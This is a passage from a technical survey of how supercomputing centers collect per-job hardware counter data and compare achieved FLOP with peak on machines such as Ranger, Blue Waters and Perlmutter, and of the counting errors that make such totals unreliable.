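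If the monitor writes the job number next to each reading, the center doesn't have to match readings to jobs later. This labeling depends on the scheduler's scripts. In HPCPerfStats, the prolog script writes the job number to a small file on the node before a job, and the epilog script replaces it with a dash afterward. If either script fails, the readings carry the wrong job number or none.

Because the readings are matched to jobs later, the monitoring needs no information about jobs and can carry on unchanged when a center replaces its scheduler. Cankur and colleagues could even assign Perlmutter's readings to individual steps within a job, because Slurm records when each step started and ended. But the clocks have to agree, and the readings don't line up with the job's boundaries. With a reading every ten seconds, the first one inside a job can come almost ten seconds after the start,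 and the last one almost ten seconds before the end. The difference between them can therefore miss up to 20 seconds of work, which is 0.6% of a one-hour job but 11% of a three-minute job. XDMoD's guide includes an option to take extra readings in the prolog and epilog, which solves this problem.

Cankur and colleagues also removed a good deal of data after matching: readings that belonged to no job, jobs by staff, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs with an average GPU utilization below 1%. Browne and colleagues left out jobs shorter than ten minutes on Ranger. These exclusions make sense in a study of typical scientific work, but a center that charged for operations couldn't do the same, because users could then split their work into two-minute jobs and pay nothing.

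Published accounts differ on whether Perlmutter's GPU readings have job numbers. Cankur and colleagues write that they don't. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026), which uses data from the same machine and month, describes readings that come with job and node numbers, and matches them by job number as well as by node and time. The two groups may have worked with different exports of the data.

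Storing counter data in local files keeps monitoring traffic off the network while jobs run, but a crash can destroy the data. A central store lets staff examine a job while it is still running and compare all nodes at the same moment. Bauer, Brandt and colleagues (2016), at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications and Sandia National Laboratories, read processor counters on all nodes at synchronized times for this kind of comparison. They accepted much less detail than a programmer would want when tuning a single code. LRZ built its own tree of programs to summarize PerSyst's data on the way to the central store. *Always-On Application Introspection* (Weidendorfer, 2024) describes LRZ's switch to a general monitoring database for SuperMUC-NG.

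**Shared or exclusive nodes.** Most of the monitoring described here relies on each job having its nodes to itself. HPCPerfStats keeps the job number in a file that holds only one, so a second job starting on the same node would overwrite the first job's number. A center could still separate floating-point counts on a shared node, because every core has its own counters and the scheduler can give each job its own cores. Memory traffic is harder to separate because its counters are in the memory controllers, which all the cores of a processor share.

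Giving each job exclusive use of a node wastes hardware when jobs are small. On Perlmutter, 85% of the GPU jobs that Cankur and colleagues studied ran on a single node. Among jobs that used their GPUs very unevenly, they found that about half left three-quarters of their GPUs underused, mostly by holding four GPUs and using only one.

ClusterCockpit, an open-source monitoring system from the center in Erlangen that develops LIKWID, is also built around jobs, with hooks for the prolog and epilog. Centers can combine it with their own collection software. Eitzinger (2026), in *ClusterCockpit*, presents an experimental addition that adjusts each node's settings while a job runs, to save energy or to keep the whole cluster under a power limit. The addition works only for jobs that don't share their nodes and doesn't support GPUs yet.

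### What the centers do with the records

NCAR's staff looked for slow programs on Bluefire by reading its floating-point counters with a command that IBM supplied for its own operating system. In some of these programs, processes moved between cores, away from the data in the nearby cache, and fixing each process to one core made the programs faster. Others had memory leaks, meaning they kept allocating memory without releasing it. Del Vento and colleagues report that run times typically fell by 10 to 20%. The staff had picked these programs because they ran badly, so that figure is a poor guide to how much faster the average job could be.

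TACC's results were similar. Evans and colleagues describe five cases in which a nightly test flagged a job and a consultant followed it up:

- A simulation of turbulent flow took 1.1 cycles per instruction. After changes to two routines, its main loop ran 10% faster.
- A simulation of black holes had used 239,631 service units in three months. The user had compiled it without any optimization, and one of its 512 processes spent time joining and deleting files. After TACC fixed both, the user reported that runs took 14 hours instead of 19.
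- A research group was using a program for particle physics without knowing that a newer version contained faster routines for its matrix arithmetic. With these routines, one of its applications took 11% less time.
- Two users had reserved several nodes for programs that could run on only one. One of them was the owner of the seven-node job.

Evans and colleagues call most of the improvements modest. But the black-hole project could have done the same work with about 62,000 fewer service units if all its runs had shortened by as much. Users have a good reason to cooperate with this kind of monitoring, since faster programs use less of their allocation. Every day, TACC also found several jobs that had idle nodes, and each of these jobs used a significant number of service units.

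The tests only suggest where to look. TACC's consultants began each case by asking whether the user had meant to run the program that way, because users often run programs inefficiently on purpose. Cycles per instruction can also mislead, because vector instructions may take longer than simple ones, so using them can raise a program's cycles per instruction while making it faster. The particle-physics program on SuperMUC had a high value even though, according to Brayford and colleagues, its arithmetic performance was good. They also compiled an earthquake simulation with and without optimization. The unoptimized version executed almost no vector instructions, so in that case staff could tell from the stored counts that someone had compiled the program badly.

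Monitoring systems now commonly flag jobs automatically. ClusterCockpit recognizes common programs, such as the molecular simulation code GROMACS, and tags jobs that behave abnormally. Browne and colleagues profiled five of Ranger's heaviest users, comparing each with the average user on eight measurements. One had a lot of idle processor time and heavy file traffic, which meant that that user's jobs spent most of their time reading and writing. Centers also show users more of the data. *Towards Application Agnostic HPC Profiling* (Jajula, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes a report card under development for Perlmutter that summarizes a job's performance from GPU and network readings, without any work by the user.

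Centers restrict who can see these records because the records show what researchers are running and how well it runs. At LRZ, users see only their own jobs, and a project's master user can see all of the project's jobs. ClusterCockpit has separate roles for users, project managers, support staff and administrators, and a center can hide particular measurements from some of these roles. In HPCPerfStats, a center can exclude all jobs in certain queues from the website.

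The newest use of the counters is to predict which jobs will run slowly. The same job can take longer on one day than on another, often because other jobs are crowding the network. Cankur grouped similar jobs on Perlmutter using Slurm's records and trained a model for each group on the network counters. For most groups, the models could predict from the first eight minutes of a run whether it would be slower than others in its group. The method needs no changes to users' programs and no knowledge of what they compute.

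## Comparing achieved FLOP with peak

Once a center has FLOP counts for every job, it can add them up and divide the total by the machine's peak. The two clearest results, from machines about fifteen years apart, are both around 3% of peak.

### From the SP2 to Perlmutter

The older result is from the IBM SP2 at NASA's NAS facility. Every 15 minutes, a script read the counters on all nodes available to users, whether or not a job was running on them. According to *Measurement of a Scientific Workload using the IBM Hardware Performance Monitor*, the machine averaged 1.3 GFLOP/s between July 1996 and March 1997. Its 144 nodes each had a peak of 267 MFLOP/s, or 38.4 GFLOP/s in total, so the machine achieved about 3% of its peak. The count included additions, multiplications and multiply-adds. It omitted divisions because of a fault in the monitor, but these typically made up only about 3% of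 NAS's floating-point operations.

The figure is low partly because the nodes were running jobs only 64% of the time. Counting only that time raises the average from 9 MFLOP/s per node to about 14, or 5% of peak. Jobs longer than ten minutes averaged 19 MFLOP/s per node, or 7%. The machine's share of peak over the same nine months is therefore 3%, 5% or 7%, depending on which hours and jobs are averaged. All three are far below the 90% of peak (240 MFLOP/s) that a single node reached when it multiplied matrices small enough to fit in its cache.

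Browne and colleagues added up the SSE floating-point operations of 521,010 jobs run on Ranger from June 2011 to January 2013. The machine averaged less than 20 TFLOP/s, under 3.5% of its peak of 579 TFLOP/s. The highest values in their data were below 50 TFLOP/s, or 9% of peak, although short bursts between the ten-minute readings may have gone higher. They didn't compare Ranger with TACC's Lonestar4, for which they had data on 337,011 jobs, because the floating-point event on Lonestar4's Intel processors didn't count SSE operations in the same way.

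The next large study covered Blue Waters, a Cray at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois with a peak of 13.34 PFLOP/s. Jones, White and colleagues (2017), in *FINAL REPORT WORKLOAD ANALYSIS OF BLUE WATERS (ACI 1650758)*, analyzed about 4.5 million jobs from April 2013 to September 2016. The processors' counters could record floating-point operations, but the center had counter data only from September 2015. The study used the counters mainly to estimate how busy the processors were. The report's summary gives GPU utilization for individual programs instead of achieved FLOP/s as a share of peak. One program, MELD, kept its GPUs in use over 90% of the time, while three of the best-known simulation codes averaged less than 30%.

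Brayford and colleagues report that SeisSol, the earthquake simulation mentioned earlier, sustained 1.42 PFLOP/s on all 147,456 cores of SuperMUC's first phase, or 44.5% of peak. They took this figure from earlier measurements of SeisSol and give no average for everything that ran on SuperMUC.

Two other figures, 14% and 11%, are projections rather than measured averages for whole machines. Domke, Matsumura and colleagues (2019), in *Double-precision FPUs in High-Performance Computing*, ran proxy programs, small programs that imitate the main calculation of a large scientific code, on three kinds of Intel node. They matched each field of science to a proxy and weighted the results by the node-hours each field used in a year. This gave about 14% of peak for the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) near Chicago and about 11% for the K computer in Japan.

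These projections don't use counter readings from either center's machines. They are probably too high, because Domke and colleagues measured only each proxy's main calculation and left out setup and finishing time. The 14% figure presumably comes from the conventional Xeon node, where the highest result was 21.5% of peak. It can't be an average of the results from Knights Landing, one of the three processors, because no proxy exceeded 10.5% of peak on that chip.

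The two studies of Perlmutter estimate operations from pipe activity. Both examine what limits the jobs, and neither reports an average share of peak. *System-Wide Roofline Profiling*, by Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues, uses readings taken every second in July 2024 from the nodes whose A100 GPUs have 40 GB of memory. The readings cover over 135,000 jobs and more than 650 programs, and Austin and colleagues classified 46% of the samples as memory-bound. Cankur and colleagues studied 75,703 jobs from March 2025, on nodes with 40 GB and 80 GB GPUs, and classified 88% of samples and 81% of jobs as memory-bound.

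| Machine and period | Jobs | Basis of the figure | Result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's SP2, July 1996 to March 1997 | All work on the machine | Count of additions, multiplications and multiply-adds | 1.3 of 38.4 GFLOP/s (about 3%) | Measured |
| Ranger, June 2011 to January 2013 | 521,010 | Count of SSE operations | Under 20 of 579 TFLOP/s (under 3.5%) | Measured |
| Blue Waters, April 2013 to September 2016 | About 4.5 million | Time in which each GPU was in use | Under 30% to over 90%, depending on the program | Measured, but not in FLOP |
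| SuperMUC, phase 1 | One program, SeisSol | Separate performance measurements | 1.42 of about 3.2 PFLOP/s (44.5%) | Measured for one program |
| ALCF, one year | None | Proxy programs and node-hours by field | About 14% | Projected |
| K computer, one year | None | Proxy programs and node-hours by field | About 11% | Projected |
| Perlmutter (40 GB GPUs), July 2024 | Over 135,000 | Pipe and memory activity, all number formats | 46% of samples memory-bound | Estimated |
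| Perlmutter (all GPU nodes), March 2025 | 75,703 | Pipe and memory activity, 64-bit format | 88% of samples and 81% of jobs memory-bound | Estimated |

### Why Ranger's busy processors did so little arithmetic

According to Browne and colleagues, Ranger's processors were non-idle about 90% of the time but achieved less than 3.5% of peak. Idle time explains almost none of the gap, because counting only non-idle time would raise the share from 3.5% to 3.9%.

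The idle figure comes from the operating system, which counts a core as busy whenever a program is running on it, even if the core is waiting for data from memory or repeatedly checking whether a message has arrived from another node. The FLOP count goes up only when the core does arithmetic. An average of 20 TFLOP/s is less than one FLOP every seven cycles for each of Ranger's cores, which could do four per cycle.

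Some of the missing cycles went to other work, such as the integer arithmetic that programs use to find the next number in a table. In 16 of the 22 programs for which Domke and colleagues give a breakdown, at least half of the operations were on integers, though their tool may have overcounted these somewhat. But scientific programs often run slowly even in loops that consist mostly of floating-point arithmetic, because memory can't deliver the numbers fast enough.

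The roofline model puts a figure on this limit. It builds on the usual test for memory-bound jobs, which compares a program's FLOP per byte, called its arithmetic intensity, with the hardware's own ratio. The highest rate the program can reach is the smaller of two numbers:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, FLOP per byte × peak bytes per second)

On a chart of FLOP/s against arithmetic intensity, this limit looks like a roof, rising with intensity and then flattening at peak. The corner is called the balance point, where the program's intensity equals the hardware's ratio of peak FLOP/s to memory bandwidth. A program to the left of it is memory-bound, so adding arithmetic units wouldn't speed it up, while a program to the right is compute-bound.

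Two common calculations fall on opposite sides of the corner. The first multiplies every number in a long list by a constant, adds the matching number from a second list and stores the result in a third. For each result, the processor performs two FLOP and moves three 8-byte numbers, so the intensity is 2 ÷ 24, or about 0.08 FLOP per byte. An A100 with 40 GB of memory can move 1.555 trillion bytes per second, so however well someone writes the program, it can't run faster than 0.13 TFLOP/s, or 1.3% of the A100's 64-bit peak.

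The second calculation multiplies two square matrices with 1,000 rows each. It takes about 2 billion FLOP but involves only 3 million numbers, or 24 million bytes. If the chip has to move each number only once, the intensity is about 83 FLOP per byte, which is far to the right of the corner. This is why matrix multiplication can run close to peak. It is also why Ranger reached 433 TFLOP/s on the TOP500 benchmark, which consists mostly of such work, while its users averaged less than 20 TFLOP/s.

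The model dates from 2009, but the SP2's counters had already recorded the same pattern. On the 30 days when that machine averaged more than 2 GFLOP/s, its programs performed 0.53 floating-point operations for every floating-point instruction that moved data to or from memory, compared with 3.0 for the fast matrix multiplication. On average, users' programs used each number once or less before fetching more. But the monitor didn't record time spent waiting for messages or disks, so NAS couldn't tell how much of the shortfall came from memory.

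Programs limited by memory bandwidth tend to reach a smaller share of peak on newer hardware, because peak FLOP/s has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Based on the specifications in the Blue Waters report, the balance point is about 3.1 FLOP per byte for the machine's ordinary nodes and 5.2 for its GPUs. For the 40 GB A100 it is 6.2. A program that performs 2 FLOP per byte could reach at most 65% of peak on the ordinary nodes, 38% on the Blue Waters GPUs and 32% on the A100. If a center bought new machines every few years and its users never changed their programs, its share of peak could fall even as every job got faster.

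### One A100 sample, worked out

The Perlmutter studies apply the roofline model to each GPU reading. In the earlier example, the 64-bit pipe of an A100 was active in 20% of cycles, which gave an estimate of 1.94 TFLOP/s. Suppose that this was a 40 GB A100 and that its memory was active in 50% of cycles. With the peaks that Austin and colleagues list for this card, the other figures are:

- Memory traffic: 0.50 × 1.555 TB/s = 0.78 TB/s
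- Arithmetic intensity: 1.94 ÷ 0.78 = 2.5 FLOP per byte
- Balance point: 9.7 ÷ 1.555 = 6.2 FLOP per byte

By the criteria in both studies, a sample like this would be memory-bound if the other pipes were inactive, since 2.5 is below 6.2. The GPU achieved 20% of peak, but at 2.5 FLOP per byte it could have achieved at most 2.5 × 1.555, or 3.9 TFLOP/s, so it reached half of what was possible for this program.

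The calculation needs only two activity readings and two numbers from a data sheet, so a center can repeat it for billions of samples. But it has the same errors as other activity-based estimates, such as the assumption that every instruction is a fused multiply-add. A GPU also runs its threads in groups that execute the same instruction together, and Austin and colleagues point out that a program can switch off some of the threads in a group. The pipe is then just as active but performs fewer operations, so the estimate is too high.

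Both errors make the estimated FLOP too high. Austin and colleagues write that this makes the arithmetic intensity too low, but that seems to be a mistake, because overestimating FLOP for the same number of bytes makes the intensity too high. If so, some of the samples they call compute-bound are really memory-bound. Cankur and colleagues use the same method, so the same would apply to their results.

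### Why one study finds 46% and the other 88%

Two studies of the same machine differ surprisingly widely, even though they are less than a year apart and share two authors. Their definitions explain part of the difference.

Austin and colleagues combine all the pipes before dividing by memory traffic, weighting 16-bit operations by 0.25, 32-bit operations by 0.5, and 64-bit and tensor operations by 1. Cankur and colleagues base their main result on the 64-bit pipe alone. If a GPU does only 32-bit arithmetic during a sample, its 64-bit intensity is zero, and the sample counts as memory-bound even if the GPU is computing at full speed. Cankur and colleagues get similar proportions for the other pipes, but they also analyze each of those separately. When Austin and colleagues look only at 64-bit arithmetic, 62% of their measurements fall below the balance point, which is much closer to 88%.

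The studies also seem to treat zeros differently. When Austin and colleagues tested the readings against programs with a known rate, about 15% of samples showed no floating-point activity, even during steady computation. They discarded every such sample from the real workload, including those taken when the GPU was in fact doing no arithmetic. Cankur and colleagues don't list this among their filters. If Austin and colleagues had kept the all-zero samples and counted them as memory-bound, and these made up 15% of the total, their 62% would have become about 68%.

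That leaves about 20 percentage points to explain. The studies cover different months, sampling intervals and sets of nodes, and Cankur and colleagues removed short jobs and jobs that hardly used their GPUs. Neither study tests how much these choices affect the results. It's safe to conclude that memory limits a large part of Perlmutter's workload, but a figure like "81% of jobs" depends heavily on the definition used.

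The estimated total number of operations is even more sensitive to an assumption about number formats. Austin and colleagues estimate that, on Perlmutter, about two-thirds of all floating-point operations are 64-bit and one-third are 32-bit, while 16-bit operations are rare. Nearly half of the 64-bit share comes from the tensor pipe, whose activity reading doesn't distinguish between formats. They assume that almost all tensor activity was 64-bit, because they saw little other 16-bit work and scientific simulations seldom use the pipe's other formats. But the pipe is 16 times as fast in 16-bit as in 64-bit. If a tenth of its activity had been 16-bit, the estimated total would be about 45% higher, and 16-bit operations would make up a third of it.

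Some evidence suggests that this could matter. One of their benchmark programs, DeepCAM, trains a neural network, and they had to assume that its tensor work was 16-bit. In the March 2025 data, about 9% of jobs used the tensor pipe with little or no activity on the ordinary 64-bit pipe. Machine learning would be expected to produce this pattern, but some of these jobs may have done too little 64-bit work to pass the threshold. On a machine used mainly to train AI models, the default assumption about precision would presumably be wrong most of the time.

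### Does a low share of peak mean waste?

A center that achieves 3% of peak is not necessarily wasting the other 97% of its machine. A program like the list calculation above, which reaches 1.3% of peak on an A100, may be moving data as fast as the memory allows. Memory speed then limits the program, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle, and using them more would require changing the calculation.

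Domke and colleagues describe how NASA's Ames Research Center considered new Intel processors for its Pleiades supercomputer in 2016. The new chips had twice the peak FLOP/s of the old ones but almost the same memory bandwidth. NASA found that its programs would gain very little, and it upgraded only part of the machine. On the new nodes, the programs' share of peak would have dropped by almost half, even though people were using the machine just as well as before.

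Domke and colleagues also compared two Intel chips of nearly the same design, Knights Landing and Knights Mill. Knights Mill replaces some 64-bit units with units suited to neural networks, so its 64-bit peak is 35% lower. Most of the programs ran about equally fast on both chips. The comparison is imperfect because Knights Mill also has more cores and a higher clock rate, which helped some programs. Even so, the similar speeds would be hard to explain if 64-bit arithmetic had limited most of the programs. Only six of the 20 proxy programs appeared to be compute-bound, and integer arithmetic limited one of those.

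A memory limit doesn't explain every low share of peak FLOP. Calling a job memory-bound identifies only which limit it would hit first, and the job can be far below both the memory and compute limits. In the A100 sample above, memory was active in only half of the cycles. The program might have saturated the memory half the time and waited for another node the rest, or it might have used memory at half speed throughout. A single averaged reading can't distinguish the two. Memory can also hold up a program without being busy, if each piece of data has to arrive before the program can determine which one to fetch next. Domke and colleagues suspect that this is why HPCG, a benchmark designed to imitate such work, got no benefit from the much faster memory on the Knights chips.

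Compute-bound jobs don't necessarily use their GPUs well either. Cankur and colleagues measured how steadily each job used its GPUs by comparing average utilization with the highest reading. For the typical compute-bound job, the average on the least steady GPU was 11% of the highest reading, compared with 47% for the typical memory-bound job. Many jobs labeled compute-bound apparently worked in short bursts between long pauses. Memory-bound jobs also tended to use more energy than compute-bound jobs with similar GPU-hours, which suggests that their GPUs were doing more.

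Even a job that keeps memory fully busy may be moving more data than it has to. Programmers can often reorganize a calculation to work on a small block of numbers while they are still in the cache, or store the numbers in a smaller format where the science allows it. Both changes raise the FLOP per byte, and therefore the highest rate the program can reach. The counters can't show whether these changes are worth a programmer's time, which depends on how much the program runs.

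Idle time is usually a better first check for waste than share of peak. Browne and colleagues plotted every Ranger user's idle node-hours against their total use. They considered most of the idle hours wasted, because very few users seemed to have left cores idle on purpose to get more memory per core. One heavy user's processors were idle for 87% of the node-hours charged, and nothing in that user's memory, file or network traffic explained it. Unexplained idle time like this is a much stronger reason to contact a user than a low FLOP rate.

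A high FLOP rate can also be misleading. Laghos, a proxy program that simulates the motion of gases, achieved roughly the same FLOP/s on the Knights chips as on the ordinary Xeon node. But it took about twice as long on the Knights chips because it performed about twice as many operations to solve the same problem. The FLOP count for the same scientific work can therefore differ between machines.

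### Where the figures for record runs come from

Headline figures for large simulations are much higher than the averages in the table because they describe one carefully tuned program, usually at its best. The highest rate reported for a parallel program on an SP2, for example, was 29 GFLOP/s. The program simulated how objects scatter radio waves and relied heavily on matrix arithmetic. NAS's monitoring software hadn't measured that rate.

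*Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example, a simulation of the universe on Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The simulation used 9,000 of Frontier's nodes for just over a week to follow four trillion particles of gas and dark matter. The paper reports a "peak performance" of 513.1 PFLOP/s. This is the highest rate the program reached, whereas "peak" has so far meant the highest rate the hardware could reach.

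Teams often get a figure like this from a profiler, a tool that counts the operations in each routine a program runs on the GPU, rather than from system-wide monitoring. Profilers can slow a program down considerably, so teams commonly use one in a separate, shorter run and only on some of the program's processes. For example, a team might profile one process per node and multiply the result by the number of processes on each node. If a program ran eight processes on each of 9,000 nodes, a rate of 513 PFLOP/s would correspond to about 7.1 TFLOP/s per process.

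The multiplication is accurate if the profiled processes do as much work as the others on average. They may not in a simulation like Frontier-E, the team's name for its run, because regions where gas collapses into galaxies need much shorter time steps than nearly empty ones, so some processes have more to calculate. Random differences would largely cancel out across 9,000 profiled processes, but a systematic difference would bias the total, for instance if the profiled process on every node also handled tasks such as writing files.

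The highest rate is also a poor basis for estimating total FLOP. Multiplying 513.1 PFLOP/s by seven days gives about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but the short-range force calculation, where most of the heavy arithmetic happens, took up only 79.6% of the run. Most of the rest went to analyzing results during the run, long-range gravity, and reading and writing data. Even at the highest rate throughout, the short-range calculation would account for only about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a week.

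Expressing the result as a percentage of the hardware's peak is also awkward. The program calculates long-range gravity in 64-bit and can do the short-range part in 32-bit, so no single peak applies. To get a job's total FLOP, a center would do better to read running counters at the start and end of the job, as TACC did on Ranger, than to extrapolate from the fastest part of the run.

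## Checking whether the counts can be trusted

Reading a running counter at the start and end of a job gives the right total only if the counter counted the right event, on every node, for the whole job. Centers have had trouble with all three conditions. These problems did little harm when centers used the counts only to find badly run jobs, but they would matter a great deal if the counts determined what a project pays.

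### Instructions that count more than once

Stampede's main processors were Intel Sandy Bridge chips. Evans and colleagues explain that on these chips, the counters for vector floating-point instructions go up when the core issues an instruction, not when the instruction retires. The core may issue an instruction before its data has arrived from a more distant cache or from main memory. It then has to issue the instruction again, possibly many times, and each attempt raises the counter even though the program gets only one result.

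Suppose a core performs 1 billion 256-bit double-precision additions, which is 4 billion FLOP. If the data are already in the nearest cache, the core issues each instruction about once and the count is right. If the data come from main memory and the core issues each instruction ten times on average, the counter rises by 10 billion, and the usual conversion gives 40 billion FLOP. TACC measured counts an order of magnitude above the expected ones.

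The overcounting factor depends on how long each program waits for data, so dividing every count by ten wouldn't correct the error. Two jobs that do the same arithmetic can get very different counts, with the higher count going to the job that waits longer. Like the overestimates on Perlmutter, this error can make a memory-bound job look compute-bound.

The problem may not be visible in the counts alone. A job that achieves 2% of peak would appear to achieve 20%, which is high for a scientific program but possible. To detect the error, someone has to run a program with a known number of operations and compare that number with the count.

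The best remedy is an event that counts retired instructions, like the one Blue Waters used on its AMD processors. TACC kept Stampede's faulty counts, but only as a rough guide to whether the compiler had produced vector instructions and whether the program was doing any work. For each successful job longer than an hour, TACC's database stored five measures, none of which was a FLOP rate: cycles per instruction, memory bandwidth, idleness, sudden changes in activity and the highest memory use.

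### Events that are missing or differ between chips

Browne and colleagues use the name "FLOPS" for the events on both Ranger and Lonestar4, even though the two machines' totals weren't comparable. They could still compare three molecular simulation programs across both machines by dividing each program's figures by the average for all jobs on the same machine. Dividing by the average cancels an error that affects every program equally. If an event registers only half of all operations, for example, the program's rate and the machine's average are both halved, and the ratio is still right. But if the event misses one type of instruction, a program that relies on that type will look slower than it is.

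Intel's later Haswell server processors, from 2014, were worse because they have no event for floating-point arithmetic. The nearest substitute counts 256-bit vector instructions of every kind, including those that only load or store data. Intel added the events for completed arithmetic instructions, described earlier, in the next generation, Broadwell.

Intel's Knights Landing chip, part of its Xeon Phi line, can count vector instructions, but the count mixes floating-point and integer work. A program can also tell a 512-bit instruction to skip some of its eight numbers, and the count doesn't reflect this. Stampede's nodes contained an earlier Xeon Phi as a coprocessor alongside the main processors. These coprocessors provided most of the machine's peak performance, but TACC Stats didn't support them yet in 2014, so any arithmetic on them was missing from the records.

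Centers with chips that can't count FLOP reliably can report other measures. In *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD*, Simakov, White and colleagues (2018) studied six years of jobs on supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation. The machines included Comet in San Diego, which had Haswell processors, and TACC's Stampede2, which started with Knights Landing processors. The researchers defined measures of processor time, running threads, memory, file traffic and network traffic, but not FLOP. They don't explain the omission, but a FLOP figure for all the machines would have had to combine counts of different things, and some chips had no suitable event to count.

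### Users who take over the counters

Because TACC Stats ignores any counter that a user has taken over, the center loses its count until the next job starts. If a user starts a profiler one hour into a ten-hour job, the center has valid readings for the first hour only. It can estimate the job's total by multiplying that hour's count by ten, but only by assuming that the program did the same amount of arithmetic every hour.

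*Dynamic Model Specific Register (MSR) Data Collection as a System Service*, by Bauer, Brandt and colleagues, describes how Blue Waters made such gaps easy to recognize. Once a minute, before reading each counter, the monitoring software read the control register that determines which event the counter counts. If the register still had the expected setting, the software stored both the setting and the count. If a user had changed the register, the software stored zeros for both. The setting for floating-point operations was 4,456,195 in decimal, so anyone who opened the file years later could check that the numbers next to that value were FLOP counts. When the job ended, the scheduler's epilog script restored the original settings for the next user.

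Software that analyzes these files has to check the setting before it subtracts one reading from another. Suppose a counter stands at 50 trillion when a user takes it over, then shows a series of zeros, then resumes at 51 trillion. A program that treated the zeros as real readings would record 51 trillion operations in the minute after the last zero.

A user could still change the control register in the instant between the software's check and its reading of the counter, and a second check afterward wouldn't rule this out. Bauer and colleagues expected this to happen rarely and to produce at most one wrong value each time.

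Jones and colleagues report that, even with these precautions, the counters on Blue Waters could lose their settings until January 5, 2016, four months after the center began collecting counter data. They discarded the affected data. Discarding data works when the settings change through accidents or honest profiling, but not when users want to hide what they run.

### Counters that start again from zero

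The time a counter takes to wrap, or overflow and start again from zero, depends on its width and on how often the event occurs:

time to wrap = 2^bits ÷ events per second

A 48-bit counter recording 10 billion events per second wraps around to zero after 2⁴⁸ ÷ 10¹⁰, or 28,147 seconds, which is about 7.8 hours. A 32-bit counter recording 1 billion events per second wraps around after only 4.3 seconds.

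| Counter width | At 1 billion events per second | At 10 billion events per second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 seconds | 0.43 seconds |
| 48 bits | 78 hours | 7.8 hours |
| 64 bits | 585 years | 58 years |

Software can recognize and correct a single wrap, because the new reading is lower than the previous one, but it can't correct for several. At 1 billion events per second, a counter read every ten minutes has to count 600 billion events between readings. A 48-bit counter wraps at most once in that time, but a 32-bit counter wraps at least 139 times. With the 32-bit counter, the software would record about 3 billion events, or 0.5% of the true number, and the result wouldn't look unusual. Evans and colleagues therefore warn users of TACC Stats to take care if they add counters beyond those it supports.

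Wrapping also limits how far apart a center can space its readings. At peak, one of Ranger's cores would wrap its FLOP counter in eight and a half hours, but the average job, weighted by size, ran for 549 minutes, or just over nine hours. With readings only at the start and end, a job that ran at peak could have lost a whole cycle of the counter. The danger was small in practice because Ranger averaged under 3.5% of peak, and at that rate the counter would have taken about ten days to wrap.

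Software can also mistake a reset for a wrap. Suppose a counter stands at 2 trillion, a user's profiler sets it to zero, and ten minutes later it has reached 1 trillion. Software that assumes a wrap adds 281 trillion to the difference of −1 trillion and gets about 280 trillion events, or 467 billion per second. One of Ranger's cores could do at most 9.2 billion FLOP per second, so comparing each result with that peak rate would expose the mistake.

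Both large studies of recent machines filtered out impossible values like this. Cankur and colleagues removed GPU readings above their physical limit, such as a utilization of more than 100%, which made up fewer than one record in a million. They suspected that overflow had caused them. On Blue Waters, some file-system and network counters gave impossible values for a while, and the jump when they recovered made the totals for some jobs negative. Jones and colleagues ignored those counters for the affected jobs, which accounted for about 0.1% of node-hours for each type of counter. Such filters catch only errors that push a value out of its possible range. They would miss a counter that doubled its count and reported 6% of peak for a job running at 3%.

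### Jobs that drop out

A machine's total is also wrong if some jobs are missing from it. Some are missing because researchers removed them. They removed short jobs in both the Ranger and Perlmutter studies, and in the Perlmutter study they also removed staff jobs and jobs that hardly used their GPUs.

These choices affect averages more than totals. Suppose some jobs use 90 GPU-hours at 40% utilization and others use 10 GPU-hours at nearly zero. Leaving out the idle jobs raises the average from 36% to 40% but hardly changes the total number of operations. A center that wants to know how much of its machine sits unused should therefore include the idle jobs.

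Short jobs usually make little difference to a total. Blue Waters couldn't summarize single-node jobs of three minutes or less, or larger jobs of under five minutes. Jones and colleagues name short running time as the main reason a job had no summary. Yet from March 2014 on, these jobs used only 0.2% of the node-hours, compared with 2.7% for jobs in which too few nodes had data.

Missing data were a much bigger problem on Blue Waters than deliberate exclusions. The study gives the coverage of each source from April 2013 to September 2016:

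| Source | Share of jobs | Share of node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Log of program launches | 95% | 99% |
| General monitoring (memory, network, files) | 71% | 70% |
| Processor counters | 44% | 28% |
| Darshan, a tool that records programs' file access | 14% | 14% |

The counters covered so little mainly because the center started collecting them late. They were available for 13 of the 42 months (31%). They covered 44% of jobs but 28% of node-hours, which suggests that jobs in the later period were smaller or shorter. A coverage figure should therefore specify whether it refers to jobs or node-hours.

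A chart caption in the same report gives a more favorable figure, stating that 94% of jobs after March 2014 had valid data. But the table behind the chart counts node-hours, and 385 million of the 411 million node-hours had usable summaries. Those summaries are based on the general monitoring data, so a job could count as valid without any readings from the processor counters.

Blue Waters accepted a job as valid if at least 95% of its nodes had records. Missing 5% of the nodes hardly affects an average per node, but it does affect the job's total FLOP. If 50 nodes of a 1,000-node job are missing, the total will be about 5% too low unless the center scales it up, assuming that the missing nodes did as much work as the others.

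Sometimes performance data is missing for a whole machine. Simakov and colleagues had it for eight systems: four at TACC, two in San Diego, one at Louisiana State University and one in Tennessee. Three other machines then in operation, Bridges, Jetstream and Wrangler, had no such data yet. XDMoD could still report node-hours for Bridges and Jetstream, because those come from the scheduler, but it had neither scheduler data nor performance data for Wrangler.

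A correct count can also be assigned to the wrong job. On Blue Waters, some launch records were timestamped up to 30 days before or 70 days after the job whose number they carried. Some of these records were correct apart from the time, while others seemed to come from unrelated jobs and carry the wrong number. Duplicate job numbers affected another 0.1% of node-hours.

Even a correctly assigned job can't always be traced to a person. Many researchers use supercomputers through science gateways, websites that submit jobs for all their users under one shared account. In the study by Simakov and colleagues, CIPRES, the gateway with the most computing time, had supplied information on individual users for 59% of its jobs, and I-TASSER, another large gateway, had done so for 4%.

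Partial records can mislead more than missing ones. Blue Waters tracked which software libraries each program used, but it cut off the list after 4 kilobytes to save space. Large programs have long lists with the libraries at the end, so 85% of the jobs running NAMD, the machine's most-used program, had an incomplete list that showed no Fourier transform library. Jones and colleagues say it would be wrong to conclude that most NAMD jobs didn't use one.

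### Testing a counter

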